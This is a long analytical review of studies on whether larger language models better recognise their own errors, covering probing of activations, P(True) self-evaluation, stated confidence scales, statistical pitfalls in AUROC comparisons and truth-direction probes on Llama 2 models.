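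Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many items of each class a comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, starting from an AUROC of 0.80. A gap of 0.10 required between 36 and 142 items per class, and a gap of 0.02 required between 909 and 3,709. The low figures are for continuous scores from strongly correlated tests, and the high figures are for ratings in a few categories from weakly correlated tests. Stated confidence is closer to the second case because it clusters on a few round numbers.

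Testing every model on the same items helps most directly with supplied statements, because their labels are the same for every model. When models evaluate their own answers, they share the questions but not the labels, because each model gets different questions wrong. Researchers can still resample the questions to estimate the uncertainty of the gap between models, but using the same questions may help less.

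### One experiment, two trends

*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) avoids some of these problems by using many items and comparing sizes within a family. The study tested whether a model's activations just before it answers indicate if it will recall a fact. It used four sizes of Pythia, a set of open models built for studying scale, and two of Gemma 2, an open family from Google.

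They took facts about football players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and wrote each as an unfinished sentence, such as "The city of birth for the player Youri Djorkaeff is". The labels came from the model's own probabilities:

1. They ranked every token the model could produce by its probability.
2. A token of the correct answer counted as known if it was among the 500 most probable, and as forgotten if it was in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary.
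3. The fact was known if more of its tokens were known than forgotten, and forgotten if the reverse held.

This definition of knowledge is generous, because it counts a token in 400th place as known even though the model would hardly ever write it. A model can therefore "know" a fact and still answer incorrectly, so the task is only a loose version of prediction before answering. The cut-offs may also differ in strictness between families, because 500 is a fixed number of tokens while 30% depends on vocabulary size.

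Tamoyan and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the last token of the sentence at each layer, using 70% of the 14,648 facts, and tested it on the rest. The table gives the test results for Pythia, where M stands for million and B for billion parameters.

| | 70M | 1.4B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.822 | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.794 |
| Random baseline | 0.822 | 0.803 | 0.746 | 0.674 |
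| Gain over baseline | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.081 | 0.120 |
| AUROC | 0.551 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.846 |

The gain over the baseline rises with each step up in model size because the baseline falls. Accuracy is lowest for the largest model, and the AUROC is flat after the first step.

The baseline that Tamoyan and colleagues call random appears to be the accuracy of always giving the more common label. For Gemma 2 2B, 50.4% of the facts were labeled "known", and the baseline was 0.501 on the training facts and 0.509 on the test facts. For Pythia 70M, about 82% of the facts were labeled "forgotten", so always giving that label scored 0.822, and a probe could gain at most 18 points. Fewer facts were forgotten for Pythia 12B, so the labels were closer to an even split, the baseline was only 0.674, and a probe could gain up to 33 points.

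Assume that the probe's scores for known and forgotten facts follow two normal curves of equal width, that the AUROC is 0.85 for every model, and that the probe uses the best possible cut-off. With the baselines of the three larger models, the gains would then be 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12. The observed gains were 0.028, 0.081 and 0.120, so a signal of constant quality would have produced nearly the whole increase.

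The gain reflects a real effect of size, since larger Pythia models recall more facts. But this greater capability doesn't show that their activations separate recalled from forgotten facts any better.

Among the three larger models, the AUROCs differ by at most 0.015. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.007 for each, so the fall of 0.011 from 6.9B to 12B is about as large as chance would typically produce. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each player, film, city or song supplied about four facts. The jump from 0.551 to 0.842 between the smallest model and the next is too large to be sampling error, and it suggests that a model needs some minimum size before a probe can find the signal. But a single jump from a very weak model can't show what happens above that minimum.

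Tamoyan and colleagues describe their trend in two ways. When discussing the results for each model, they write that more parameters do not consistently improve the probes, and they conclude that the signal requires a model of some minimum size but does not grow in proportion to scale. In their section on scaling, which plots the gain, they instead interpret its steady rise as a sign that larger models develop more robust and generalisable representations. The AUROCs support the first description. They also write in the scaling section that test facts benefit more from scale than training facts, but this is true only of the 12B model, which gained 0.120 on test facts and 0.111 on training facts, and its baseline was also lower on the test facts.

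Gemma 2 shows the same effect in reverse. The 9B model had a slightly higher AUROC than the 2B model (0.903 and 0.896) and slightly higher accuracy (0.829 and 0.820), but a smaller gain over the baseline (0.265 and 0.311). The baseline had risen from 0.509 to 0.564, presumably because the larger model knew most of the facts. Extra knowledge moved Gemma's labels away from an even split, whereas it had moved Pythia's towards one. Measured by gain, the larger Pythia models improve and the larger Gemma model gets worse, although the AUROC hardly changes in either family.

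AUROC doesn't remove every effect of the label mix. For Gemma 2 2B, 67% of the film facts were labeled known, compared with 31% of the facts about players. A rule that classified every film and city fact as known and every other fact as forgotten would be right 65% of the time without any information about individual facts. If the type of fact predicts the label better for one model than for another, their AUROCs will differ too.

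### What else changes along with size

In the same experiment, Gemma 2 2B had a higher AUROC than Pythia 12B (0.896 compared with 0.846) with about a sixth of the parameters. Someone who tested only those two models would have concluded that detection gets worse with size. Similarly, in *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), Llama-3-8B's stated confidence separated its right and wrong answers better than Qwen3-30B's did, although Qwen3-30B is a newer model from another developer with almost four times as many parameters.

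It isn't always clear which model is larger. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Qwen3-30B uses 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than Llama-3-8B. Llama-4-Scout has 109 billion parameters in total and Llama-4-Maverick has 400 billion, but both use 17 billion per token. A trend could therefore depend on whether size is measured by total parameters or by parameters per token. For many commercial models, neither number is public.

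Liu and colleagues found the same weakness across the literature in their July 2026 survey. Published studies generally report that larger models are better at metacognition, measured as discrimination, efficiency or awareness of internal states. But Liu and colleagues attribute this to a limited number of data points, which come either from models below 9 billion parameters or from large commercial models of undisclosed size, often tested on unrelated tasks. Almost no data cover the sizes in between. The two groups also differ in developer and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. The survey also cites exceptions from a study of models trained to reason at length. In some families the smallest model discriminated best, although the study used only digit-manipulation tasks.

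Very hard tests can also exaggerate a trend with size, and very easy tests can hide one. If a small model gets almost everything wrong, there are too few correct answers to rank above the wrong ones, and if it is guessing, there is little for a signal to detect. Any larger model will then look like an improvement, as Pythia 1.4B does beside Pythia 70M. On an easy test of template sentences about cities, a model with 7 billion parameters already reached an accuracy of about 0.92, so a larger model could gain at most eight points and a real trend would flatten out.

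Researchers can also create a trend through their choice of layer. They often fit a probe at every layer and report the best test score. Servedio and colleagues, for example, compared accuracies across their tested configurations and identified layer 16 as the most consistent for Llama 2. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. Suppose the probe at every layer has a true AUROC of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.05, with independent errors across layers. The best of 6 layers, as in Pythia 70M, would average 0.86, and the best of 36, as in Pythia 12B, would average 0.91. Neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes' errors are similar, so the real bias is smaller, but it still favours the larger model.

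Choosing a prompt on the test data has the same effect. If a prompt happens to suit one model, the comparison will favour that model. Tamoyan and colleagues changed only the text given to Gemma 2 2B. Rephrasing the fact as a question first lowered their probe's AUROC from 0.896 to 0.856, and putting other facts about the same film or player first lowered it to 0.771. Both drops are larger than any difference among the three larger Pythia models.

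When another model grades the answers, its mistakes affect strong and weak models differently. Suppose the judge marks 2% of correct answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes, and a probe's true AUROC is 0.85 for both of two models. Each model answers 1,000 questions. The weaker model gets 500 right, so the judge counts 10 correct answers as errors along with the 500 real ones, and the measured AUROC is 0.84. The stronger model gets 950 right, so the judge counts 19 correct answers as errors along with only 50 real ones. More than a quarter of the answers marked wrong are then correct, and the measured AUROC is 0.75. The stronger model appears much worse at detecting its errors, although the probe's true AUROC and the judge's error rate are the same for both models.

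### The rating scale

Stated confidence also depends on the rating scale. Dai and Wang tested models on exam questions, school mathematics and popular misconceptions, and varied the scale on which the models rated their answers from 0–5 to 0–100. For all seven models tested on different scales, confidence was most informative on the 0–20 scale, while accuracy stayed within one percentage point.

The reported meta-d′ is based on how often correct and wrong answers receive confidence above a threshold, so it measures discrimination without correcting for skill at the task. Llama-4-Maverick scored 1.41 on the 0–5 confidence scale and 1.73 on the 0–20 scale. That difference of 0.32 is larger than Maverick's 0.13 lead over the smaller Scout on the 0–100 scale. Comparing Maverick's score on the 0–5 scale with Scout's 1.55 on the 0–20 scale would wrongly rank Scout higher.

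Even with both models on the same scale, the order of one pair depended on which scale was used. Scout led Qwen3-235B by 1.52 to 1.51 on the 0–100 scale but trailed it by 1.55 to 1.62 on the 0–20 scale. The 0.01 gap is too small to mean anything. The published 95% intervals for the effect of switching one model between these two scales are more than 0.1 wide. In the two families with two sizes each, the larger model led on all five scales. This is some evidence that size helps, but the larger model would lead in both families by chance one time in four.

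How researchers extract confidence also matters. Liu and colleagues compare Dai and Wang's M-ratios, which were 0.62 to 0.92 on the 0–100 scale, with values of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 from a study that used the token probabilities of models below 9 billion parameters. Someone who pooled the two studies might conclude that small models assess themselves better than large ones, but the studies also measured confidence differently.

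Calibration has a similar weakness. Ratings on a 0–100 scale bunch on a few values, so the calibration error depends on where the bins begin and end. For GPT-5.2 on the exam questions, Dai and Wang obtained 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. That difference of 0.031 is almost as large as the 0.033 gap between GPT-5.2 and Maverick with equal-width bins.

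### A study that could answer the question

A convincing study would compare models of different sizes within each of several families. Five sizes per family would be a reasonable minimum, since AUROC would rise at every step by chance only one time in 120. But perfect order is too strict a test, because noise can swap two neighbours even when the trend is real. A better test would fit a line for each family to AUROC against the logarithm of parameter count. If size had no effect, about half the lines would rise, and all six lines in a study of six families would rise one time in 64.

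All the models should be tested on the same items, with enough range in difficulty that the smallest model gets a fair number right and the largest still gets a fair number wrong. Collecting enough wrong answers from the largest model can take many questions. Even in the most favourable case calculated by Emir and colleagues, detecting a gap of 0.02 requires 909 items of each class, and a model with 95% accuracy has to answer about 18,000 questions to produce 909 errors. The study should include supplied statements as well as the models' own answers, because only the supplied statements have the same labels for every model. Researchers could also sample equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model. This would make the base rate the same for every model, but the errors a stronger model still makes might be harder to detect.

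A study should split the items into three parts, one to fit the probes, one to choose the layer and prompt, and one to use only once, for the final score. Otherwise, a model with more layers could score higher just because there were more layers to choose from. People should grade a random sample of every model's answers to show how often the automatic judge misgrades each model's correct answers and how often it misgrades the wrong ones. Measuring stated confidence on at least two rating scales would show whether the models' ranking depends on the scale.

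The study should report AUROC and calibration separately, along with each model's accuracy and the share of each label. For calibration, the researchers should fix the bins before seeing the results and publish the distribution of ratings with the calibration error. Readers can tell that the falling baseline produced most of the gain only because Tamoyan and colleagues published their baselines.

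Finally, both the individual estimates and the trend need confidence intervals. The trend can be measured as the change in AUROC for each tenfold increase in parameters. Researchers can calculate its interval by resampling model families and questions, keeping questions about the same person or film together. An interval from 0.01 to 0.03 would establish a modest improvement, and one from −0.005 to 0.005 would show that size hardly matters over the range tested. An interval from −0.05 to 0.08 would leave it unclear whether size helps, even if AUROC rose with each increase in size among the models studied.

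## Do larger models judge their own answers better when asked?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues came fairly close to such a design, though with only one family of models. Their four models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. All were base models, which are trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants. Self-evaluation improved with size on nearly every task. Later results are less consistent. In some, self-evaluation improved only up to a few billion parameters, and on one set of questions the smallest model did best.

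### Four sizes of base model

The first tests used multiple-choice questions. Each question labeled its options with letters, and the probability the model gave each letter served as its confidence in that option. On BIG Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups, larger models had lower calibration error, and putting five solved examples in the prompt lowered it further.

The question format mattered a great deal. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out an option instead of giving its letter. One likely reason is that the same answer can be written in several ways ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"), which splits its probability among them. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered accuracy and calibration, and even the 52B model chose that option too rarely. A model can do well on lettered options just by ranking them,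 but self-evaluation requires it to judge one answer alone.

The True/False prompt behind P(True) tests this more directly. When given answers of which half were correct, the 52B model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues then had models judge their own answers on five kinds of task: trivia, the missing last word of a passage, arithmetic, school mathematics problems and short programs. They sampled each answer according to the model's own probabilities so that even a strong model would produce some wrong ones.

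The simplest prompt contained six varied, hand-written examples. P(True) then noticeably separated the 52B model's right answers from its wrong ones, but the values were poorly calibrated. They were typically near 50%, and on arithmetic almost every answer scored above 50%, whether right or wrong. Using twenty examples from the same task made calibration much better. It improved AUROC less, perhaps because the examples mainly showed the model how often such answers are correct.

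Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the five answers are James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and Thomas Jefferson (twice). When the model judges "James Monroe", it can see that Jefferson came up more often. Showing the extra answers improved results on all the short-answer tasks but helped less with programs and worked solutions, where two correct answers can look very different.

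Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge answers from the other sizes. Larger models had higher AUROCs as judges, even when judging their own answers, although a large model's answers are harder to judge than a small one's. These results are the most relevant because a model doesn't get a higher AUROC simply by answering more questions correctly. However, they come from four models in one family and five tasks, and the researchers called their observations about capability trends "limited in power and scope".

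### Gains that depend on accuracy

Kadavath and colleagues also compared the accuracy of all of a model's answers with the accuracy of those it rated more than 50% likely to be true (P(True) above 0.5). The answers above 0.5 were much more accurate, and the difference grew with model size. The researchers took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

The growing difference is weaker evidence than it seems. If a is the model's accuracy, t the share of its correct answers that it accepts and f the share of its wrong answers that it accepts, then the accuracy among accepted answers is

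at / (at + (1 − a)f).

Suppose a model accepts 70% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, whatever its size.

| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.6% | 10.6 points | 12% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 20.0 points | 40% |
| 90% | 95.5% | 5.5 points | 55% |

The model judges its answers equally well in every row, but the gain nearly doubles when accuracy rises from 10% to 50%. On tasks that the smallest models almost always failed, such as programming, part of the growing difference would have appeared even if judgement had not improved.

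The Brier score has the opposite fault, because it makes models that are nearly always wrong look better than they are. This made the trend with size look unpromising on arithmetic, programming and school mathematics.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later study of base models, used a measure like the one in the last column. It sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model score them, and discarded those with low scores. It called the resulting gain in accuracy the generation-verification gap. It also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible.

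On mathematics problems, when the model justified its verdict in writing and gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model). Song and colleagues conjecture that the relationship is linear in the logarithm of compute. They found no similar trend in the absolute gap. In one comparison of Qwen-2 models, with the probability of the word "Correct" as the score, the absolute gap was 3.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 5.3 at 1.5 billion and 2.4 at 72 billion.

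The table shows that the relative gap can rise with accuracy alone, so its growth doesn't prove that larger models judge better. A gap of zero is more informative because it means that the scores don't help. Song and colleagues found gaps of zero or below for nearly every scoring method in their smallest models and in Llama-2 7B, while medium and large models always had positive gaps when they gave written justifications. This suggests that a model needs a minimum level of ability to check its own mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence that checking improves steadily above that level.

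### Four signals from one family

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, nearly all of them chat models. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 multiple-choice questions. In a single prompt, they asked each model for a short explanation, an answer, wording that conveyed any doubt, and a confidence from 0 to 100.

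Tao and colleagues took three signals from each reply: the stated confidence, the average probability of the reply's tokens, and hedging. To measure hedging, they had a second model rate how certain the reply sounded, based on words such as "probably". For Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, they also sampled ten more answers and counted how many agreed with the original. They did not test P(True). The table gives the AUROC of each signal for the Qwen3 chat models that use all their parameters for every token.

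| Parameters | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token probability | Hedging | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 25% | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| 1.7B | 40% | 0.584 | 0.616 | 0.778 | 0.698 |
| 4B | 53% | 0.691 | 0.654 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| 8B | 59% | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| 14B | 63% | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| 32B | 70% | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

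The 0.6-billion-parameter model's stated confidence was barely better than guessing. Stated confidence improved with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. With this many questions, the standard error is about 0.005, so the small decline from 8 billion to 32 billion is probably real, though it would make little practical difference. Qwen3-30B, which uses only 3 billion parameters per token, scored 0.733, higher than any model in the table.

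The other signals give different results for the same models. Agreement among samples was still improving at 32B, while hedging had its highest AUROC in the two smallest models. Tao and colleagues attribute the hedging result to small models often failing to follow the instructions. The second model rated these failed replies as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the high AUROC reflects failed replies more than any awareness of error.

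In other families, stated confidence kept improving as models got larger. For Google's Gemma 3, the AUROC rose from 0.513 at 1 billion parameters to 0.616 at 4 billion, 0.678 at 12 billion and 0.718 at 27 billion. For Meta's Llama 3.1, it was 0.599 at 8 billion, 0.638 at 70 billion and 0.712 at 405 billion. The largest Llama model only matched Qwen3-8B, which has about a fiftieth of the parameters. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its GPT-4.1 models, but the mid-sized "mini" scored 0.765, slightly above the full model's 0.748.

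Calibration improved more steadily with size, but this may have little to do with self-assessment. The calibration error of Qwen3's stated confidence fell from 0.663 at 0.6B to 0.228 at 32B. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. This sum is between 0.90 and 0.93 for all six models in the table, so their average stated confidence seems to have been about 90% regardless of size, and the error shrank because the larger models' accuracy was closer to that level. The same sum is about 0.955 for the three smaller Gemma 3 models, although their accuracy ranges from 17.5% to 60.7%.

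Missing replies make the comparison less reliable. Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of replies on average, and up to 5,000 for Qwen3-0.6B, because their software could not extract an answer or a confidence level. They showed that random subsets of at least half the questions gave similar scores, but models do not fail at random. If a smaller model fails mostly on hard questions, it is scored on an easier set of questions than the larger models are.

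### Five models without a clear trend

The earlier comparison of GPT-4.1 with Ministral-3-3B is part of a larger experiment by Kapikiran and colleagues, which tested nine scoring methods on five models and three question sets. P(True) uses one answer per question. The other methods sample four answers, then choose and score one. Two use only the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the rest ask the model to pick the best candidate, to judge a candidate, or both. Some versions add "none of the above" to the candidates and treat its probability as a sign of doubt. Adding this option raised the AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons on GPT-4.1 and Ministral, although it had confused the base models of 2022 when they could choose it as their answer.

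Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that self-evaluated confidence is largely as reliable in small models as in large ones. They call this calibration, but they measure AUROC, which reflects discrimination. The table gives the AUROC of P(True), followed by the best AUROC from any of the nine methods. MedMCQA contains medical entrance exam questions.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
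| GPT-4.1 (size not public) | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (about 4B) | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.74 |

On MMLU, GPT-4.1's best accuracy was 64% and Ministral's was 36%, but Ministral's AUROC was 0.10 higher. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's was 0.09 higher. The published results have no confidence intervals, but the Hanley-McNeil formula gives standard errors of about 0.014 for each model on MMLU and 0.02 on TruthfulQA, so both gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of questions. AUROC is therefore not quite stable across models, but the differences do not consistently favour larger or smaller ones.

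On MMLU, the smaller the model, the higher its best AUROC. The AUROCs of five models would fall in perfect order of size, in either direction, by chance one time in 60, and the chance of this happening on at least one of three unrelated question sets is about 5%. Each model also comes from a different family, so the models differ in many ways besides size.

Choosing the best of nine methods on the test data favours models whose scores vary most between methods. Using only P(True) halves Ministral's lead on MMLU, from 0.10 to 0.05. The choice of method matters most for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its P(True) was no better than guessing on any question set, and its best score on each set came from token probabilities, which involve no self-evaluation. The model scored 0.57 to 0.65 with the same True/False-style prompt when it judged sampled candidates, so a technical problem with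 the single-answer test may be a more likely explanation than a complete inability to judge.

The MMLU questions may also have put stronger models at a disadvantage. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, but the published prompt contains only the question, without the answer options. A question such as "Which of the following is a mammal?" then has many true answers, and a judge that compares them with one reference answer would mark most of them wrong. This would penalize models for being confident in true answers, and a stronger model would give more true answers. It might also help explain why GPT-4.1 got only 64% right. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which was one of the five models and so also graded its own answers.

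### A scale ladder that conflicts with itself

*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) compared models of different sizes within one family. In the study, groups of models revise their answers after seeing what other models said. A revision does harm only if the original answer was right, so filtering out harmful revisions requires knowing which original answers were right. Hu measured how well several signals, including stated confidence and token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones, and reported the best signal for each model.

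When Qwen2.5 chat models judged their own answers, the AUROC was near chance at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.78 at 7 billion, 0.73 to 0.77 at 14 billion, and 0.76 to 0.83 at 32 billion. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.81 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but only 0.67 on TruthfulQA. With the ARC-Challenge score, the pattern looks like the early rise and plateau of stated confidence in Qwen3.

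Other results in the same paper cast doubt on the early rise. In a test of 120 questions from each set, the 1.5B model scored 0.72 on ARC-Challenge and 0.73 on TruthfulQA, well above chance, and a 3B model scored 0.80 and 0.85. A compressed version of the 7B model scored 0.89 and 0.68. On these figures, the 72B model was no better than the 3B model.

Hu's samples are too small to show whether models' ability to judge their own answers levels off, slowly improves or slowly declines as model size increases. Hu used 200 questions for each model and question set. The 72B model answered 94% to 95.5% of the ARC questions correctly, which left about 10 errors in each of three runs. With 190 right answers and 10 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.05.

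### Why the results differ

The studies may disagree partly because their smallest models differed in capability. The smaller base models of 2022 got almost every programming and mathematics problem wrong, whereas Ministral-3-3B, a recent model, correctly answers a third of MMLU questions without seeing the options. If self-evaluation requires a minimum level of capability, the 2022 models may have reached it between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, and all five models tested by Kapikiran and colleagues may already have been above it. Qwen3 fits this explanation, since its stated confidence improved most between 0.6B and 4B, as its accuracy doubled. Llama 3.1 fits it less well, because it was still improving at 405 billion parameters. These studies provide little evidence about the largest models of 2026, and none uses calibration figures from those models' developers, which could extend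 the comparison.

The kind of model and the prompt also differ between studies. A base model depends on examples to identify the task, while a chat model can follow an instruction. Tao and colleagues found that the chat versions of Qwen3 had better calibration and discrimination than the base versions, so comparing a base model with a chat model partly measures the effect of training. In 2022 the models judged whether an answer was true, but Kapikiran and colleagues asked whether it was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", and a model might reject a correct answer for being uninformative.

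Measures also differ in whether they compare answers to different questions. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of queries people typed into Google. Accuracy rose from 14% at 1.5 billion parameters to 41% at 72 billion, but the generation-verification gap was below one point at every size. They suggest that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, so checking an answer adds nothing. Yet in 2022, P(True) had separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions.

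Both results can be correct. The gap measures whether a model can choose among its own answers to one question. If the model gives all its answers low scores because the question is hard, discarding the lowest-scoring ones won't improve accuracy on that question. Those low scores do raise an AUROC calculated over many questions, because answers to hard questions are more often wrong. Servedio and colleagues removed this clue about difficulty from their probing test. Larger models might be better at recognising hard questions without being better at choosing between two answers to the same question.

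How well a model judges its own answers also depends on the subject. Tao and colleagues found that AUROCs for hedging were over 10% higher in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law and history. Checking a calculation can help a model find an error it missed, and a larger model may be better at checking. In an extreme example, Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 models check their solutions to small sudoku puzzles. Models with up to 7 billion parameters gained no accuracy, but the 72B model's accuracy rose from 9% to 26%.

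A model may repeat a popular misconception every time it answers, so agreement among its samples may not reveal the error. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.768 for Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.53 to 0.57 for Qwen2.5-14B on 100 TruthfulQA questions in Hu's experiments. Taking 24 samples instead of 6 made little difference.

For plain facts, the effect of size may depend on how often the training text mentions them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight models from four families on sentences stating them. The models learned to tell the correct answer from a wrong one before they could produce it. Larger models learned faster, and in most cases the gap between the two abilities closed as both approached their maximum.

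The researchers found a similar pattern when they tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When a fact had little coverage, the models could neither recall nor recognise it. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with more still they could also recall it. The researchers supplied the wrong answers, so this does not directly test whether models catch their own mistakes. But it suggests why a fixed set of questions might show no steady trend as models get larger. A larger model that has learned more would be able to check some answers that a smaller model could not, but it would also stop making some of the errors that the smaller model could have caught.

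## Do truth probes work better on larger models?

SAPLMA did poorly on answers that models of about 7 billion parameters had written themselves. The probe may have been at fault, or the models may have been too small to represent truth in a form that a simple probe can find. If the models were too small, the same kind of probe should do better on larger ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and concluded that truth becomes easier to read as models grow. Later studies mostly agree, but the gains are often small and few of the studies concern a model's own mistakes.

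### A direction for truth

Most of this work assumes that a model represents truth as a direction in its activation space. If so, its activations for true and false statements would differ by roughly the same vector, whether the statements are about cities, numbers or Spanish words.

Marks and Tegmark estimated the direction with a mass-mean probe. Average the activations of the true training statements to get μ⁺, average those of the false ones to get μ⁻, and subtract:

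θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p(x) = σ(θ·x).

They first shifted the activations so that their average was zero, which puts the cut-off between true and false at θ·x = 0. Suppose each activation vector had only two numbers, with averages of (1, 0.5) for true statements and (−1, −0.5) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 1). A new statement at (0.5, −0.4) has θ·x = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the probe gives it a 0.65 probability of being true.

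Researchers more often use logistic regression to fit the weights directly to the labels, but this can move the probe away from the truth direction. If the activations also encode how famous a city is, in a direction that partly overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its boundary to cancel the interference. This helps on statements about cities but may hurt on other topics. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements is unaffected as long as famous cities are equally common in both groups.

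The tilt is useful when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. For that case, Marks and Tegmark used σ(θ·Σ⁻¹x), where the covariance matrix Σ describes how activations vary within the true group and within the false group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which statements differ for reasons other than truth. Marks and Tegmark left Σ out when testing on new datasets.

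### Why transfer matters

A probe's high accuracy on its training topic is weak evidence of a truth direction, because the probe can achieve it by using any feature that separates true from false statements on that topic. It also leaves larger models little room to improve. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes on three compressed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were already at least 80% accurate on every natural-language benchmark.

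Testing a probe on a very different topic from the one it was trained on is a harder test, because any shortcut it uses must hold on both topics for it to succeed. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", together with the "smaller than" versions. They then tested them on statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", which share almost no vocabulary with the training set. On the 13B and 70B models, every probing technique they tried was more than 95% accurate on the Spanish words.

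*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone could explain this. A classifier trained only on the words of the number statements scored 0.49 on the Spanish statements, no better than guessing, while the published mass-mean probes scored 0.97 on both the 13B and 70B models. The probes therefore used something more than wording, but this test shows no improvement from the smaller model to the larger one.

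Likelihood is a more plausible shortcut than wording. For the Spanish statements, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the log-probability that the 70B model gave the text, so a probe that measured only how likely a sentence was would also have done well. Marks and Tegmark trained such a probe on text unrelated to facts, ending in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. It was accurate on the Spanish statements but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be the less likely ones, such as statements about which country a city is not in. The model most often completes "The city of Paris is not in" with "France". Adding negated statements about cities to the training set improved accuracy on negated Spanish statements, where a probe for likelihood would fail, and this is better evidence of a truth direction than the 0.97.

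### From opposite directions to a shared one

On average across all the test sets, the probes generalised better on the larger Llama 2 models. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the mass-mean probe trained on statements about cities and their negations was an exception, doing poorly on the 70B model.

Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations for the number statements along the two directions in which they varied most. In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both kinds of statement.

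Accordingly, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements had an accuracy of 0.07 on "smaller than" statements in the 13B model. Its answers were almost all backwards, as they would be if it detected whether the first number was bigger. In the 70B model, its accuracy was 0.55, which was no longer reversed but still close to guessing. The shared direction in the plot therefore did not make a probe trained on one kind of statement useful on the other.

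Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use these directions. They added θ to the activations of a false statement and measured how far the model's output moved towards "TRUE", on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the model's confidence in true statements. With mass-mean probes trained on both kinds of number statement, the effect rose from 0.26 on the 13B model to 0.66 on the 70B. With probes trained on cities and negated cities, it fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.81. The directions influence the output, but not consistently more in the larger model. The direction trained on likely and unlikely text, which is not a truth probe, had effects of 0.70 on the 13B model and 0.68 on the 70B, so the intervention does not isolate truth very well.

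### Negation across eight models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, returned to the negation problem that Levinstein and Herrmann had found. They suspected that the models were responsible for the failures rather than the probes. For each of six topics, they trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the same facts in negated form. The base models gave these results:

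| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |

The chat versions got the same results, except that Llama 3.1 70B passed on all six topics. The type of probe made almost no difference from Llama 2 13B's chat version onwards, which supports the researchers' suspicion. They concluded that only capable models have a consistent truth direction.

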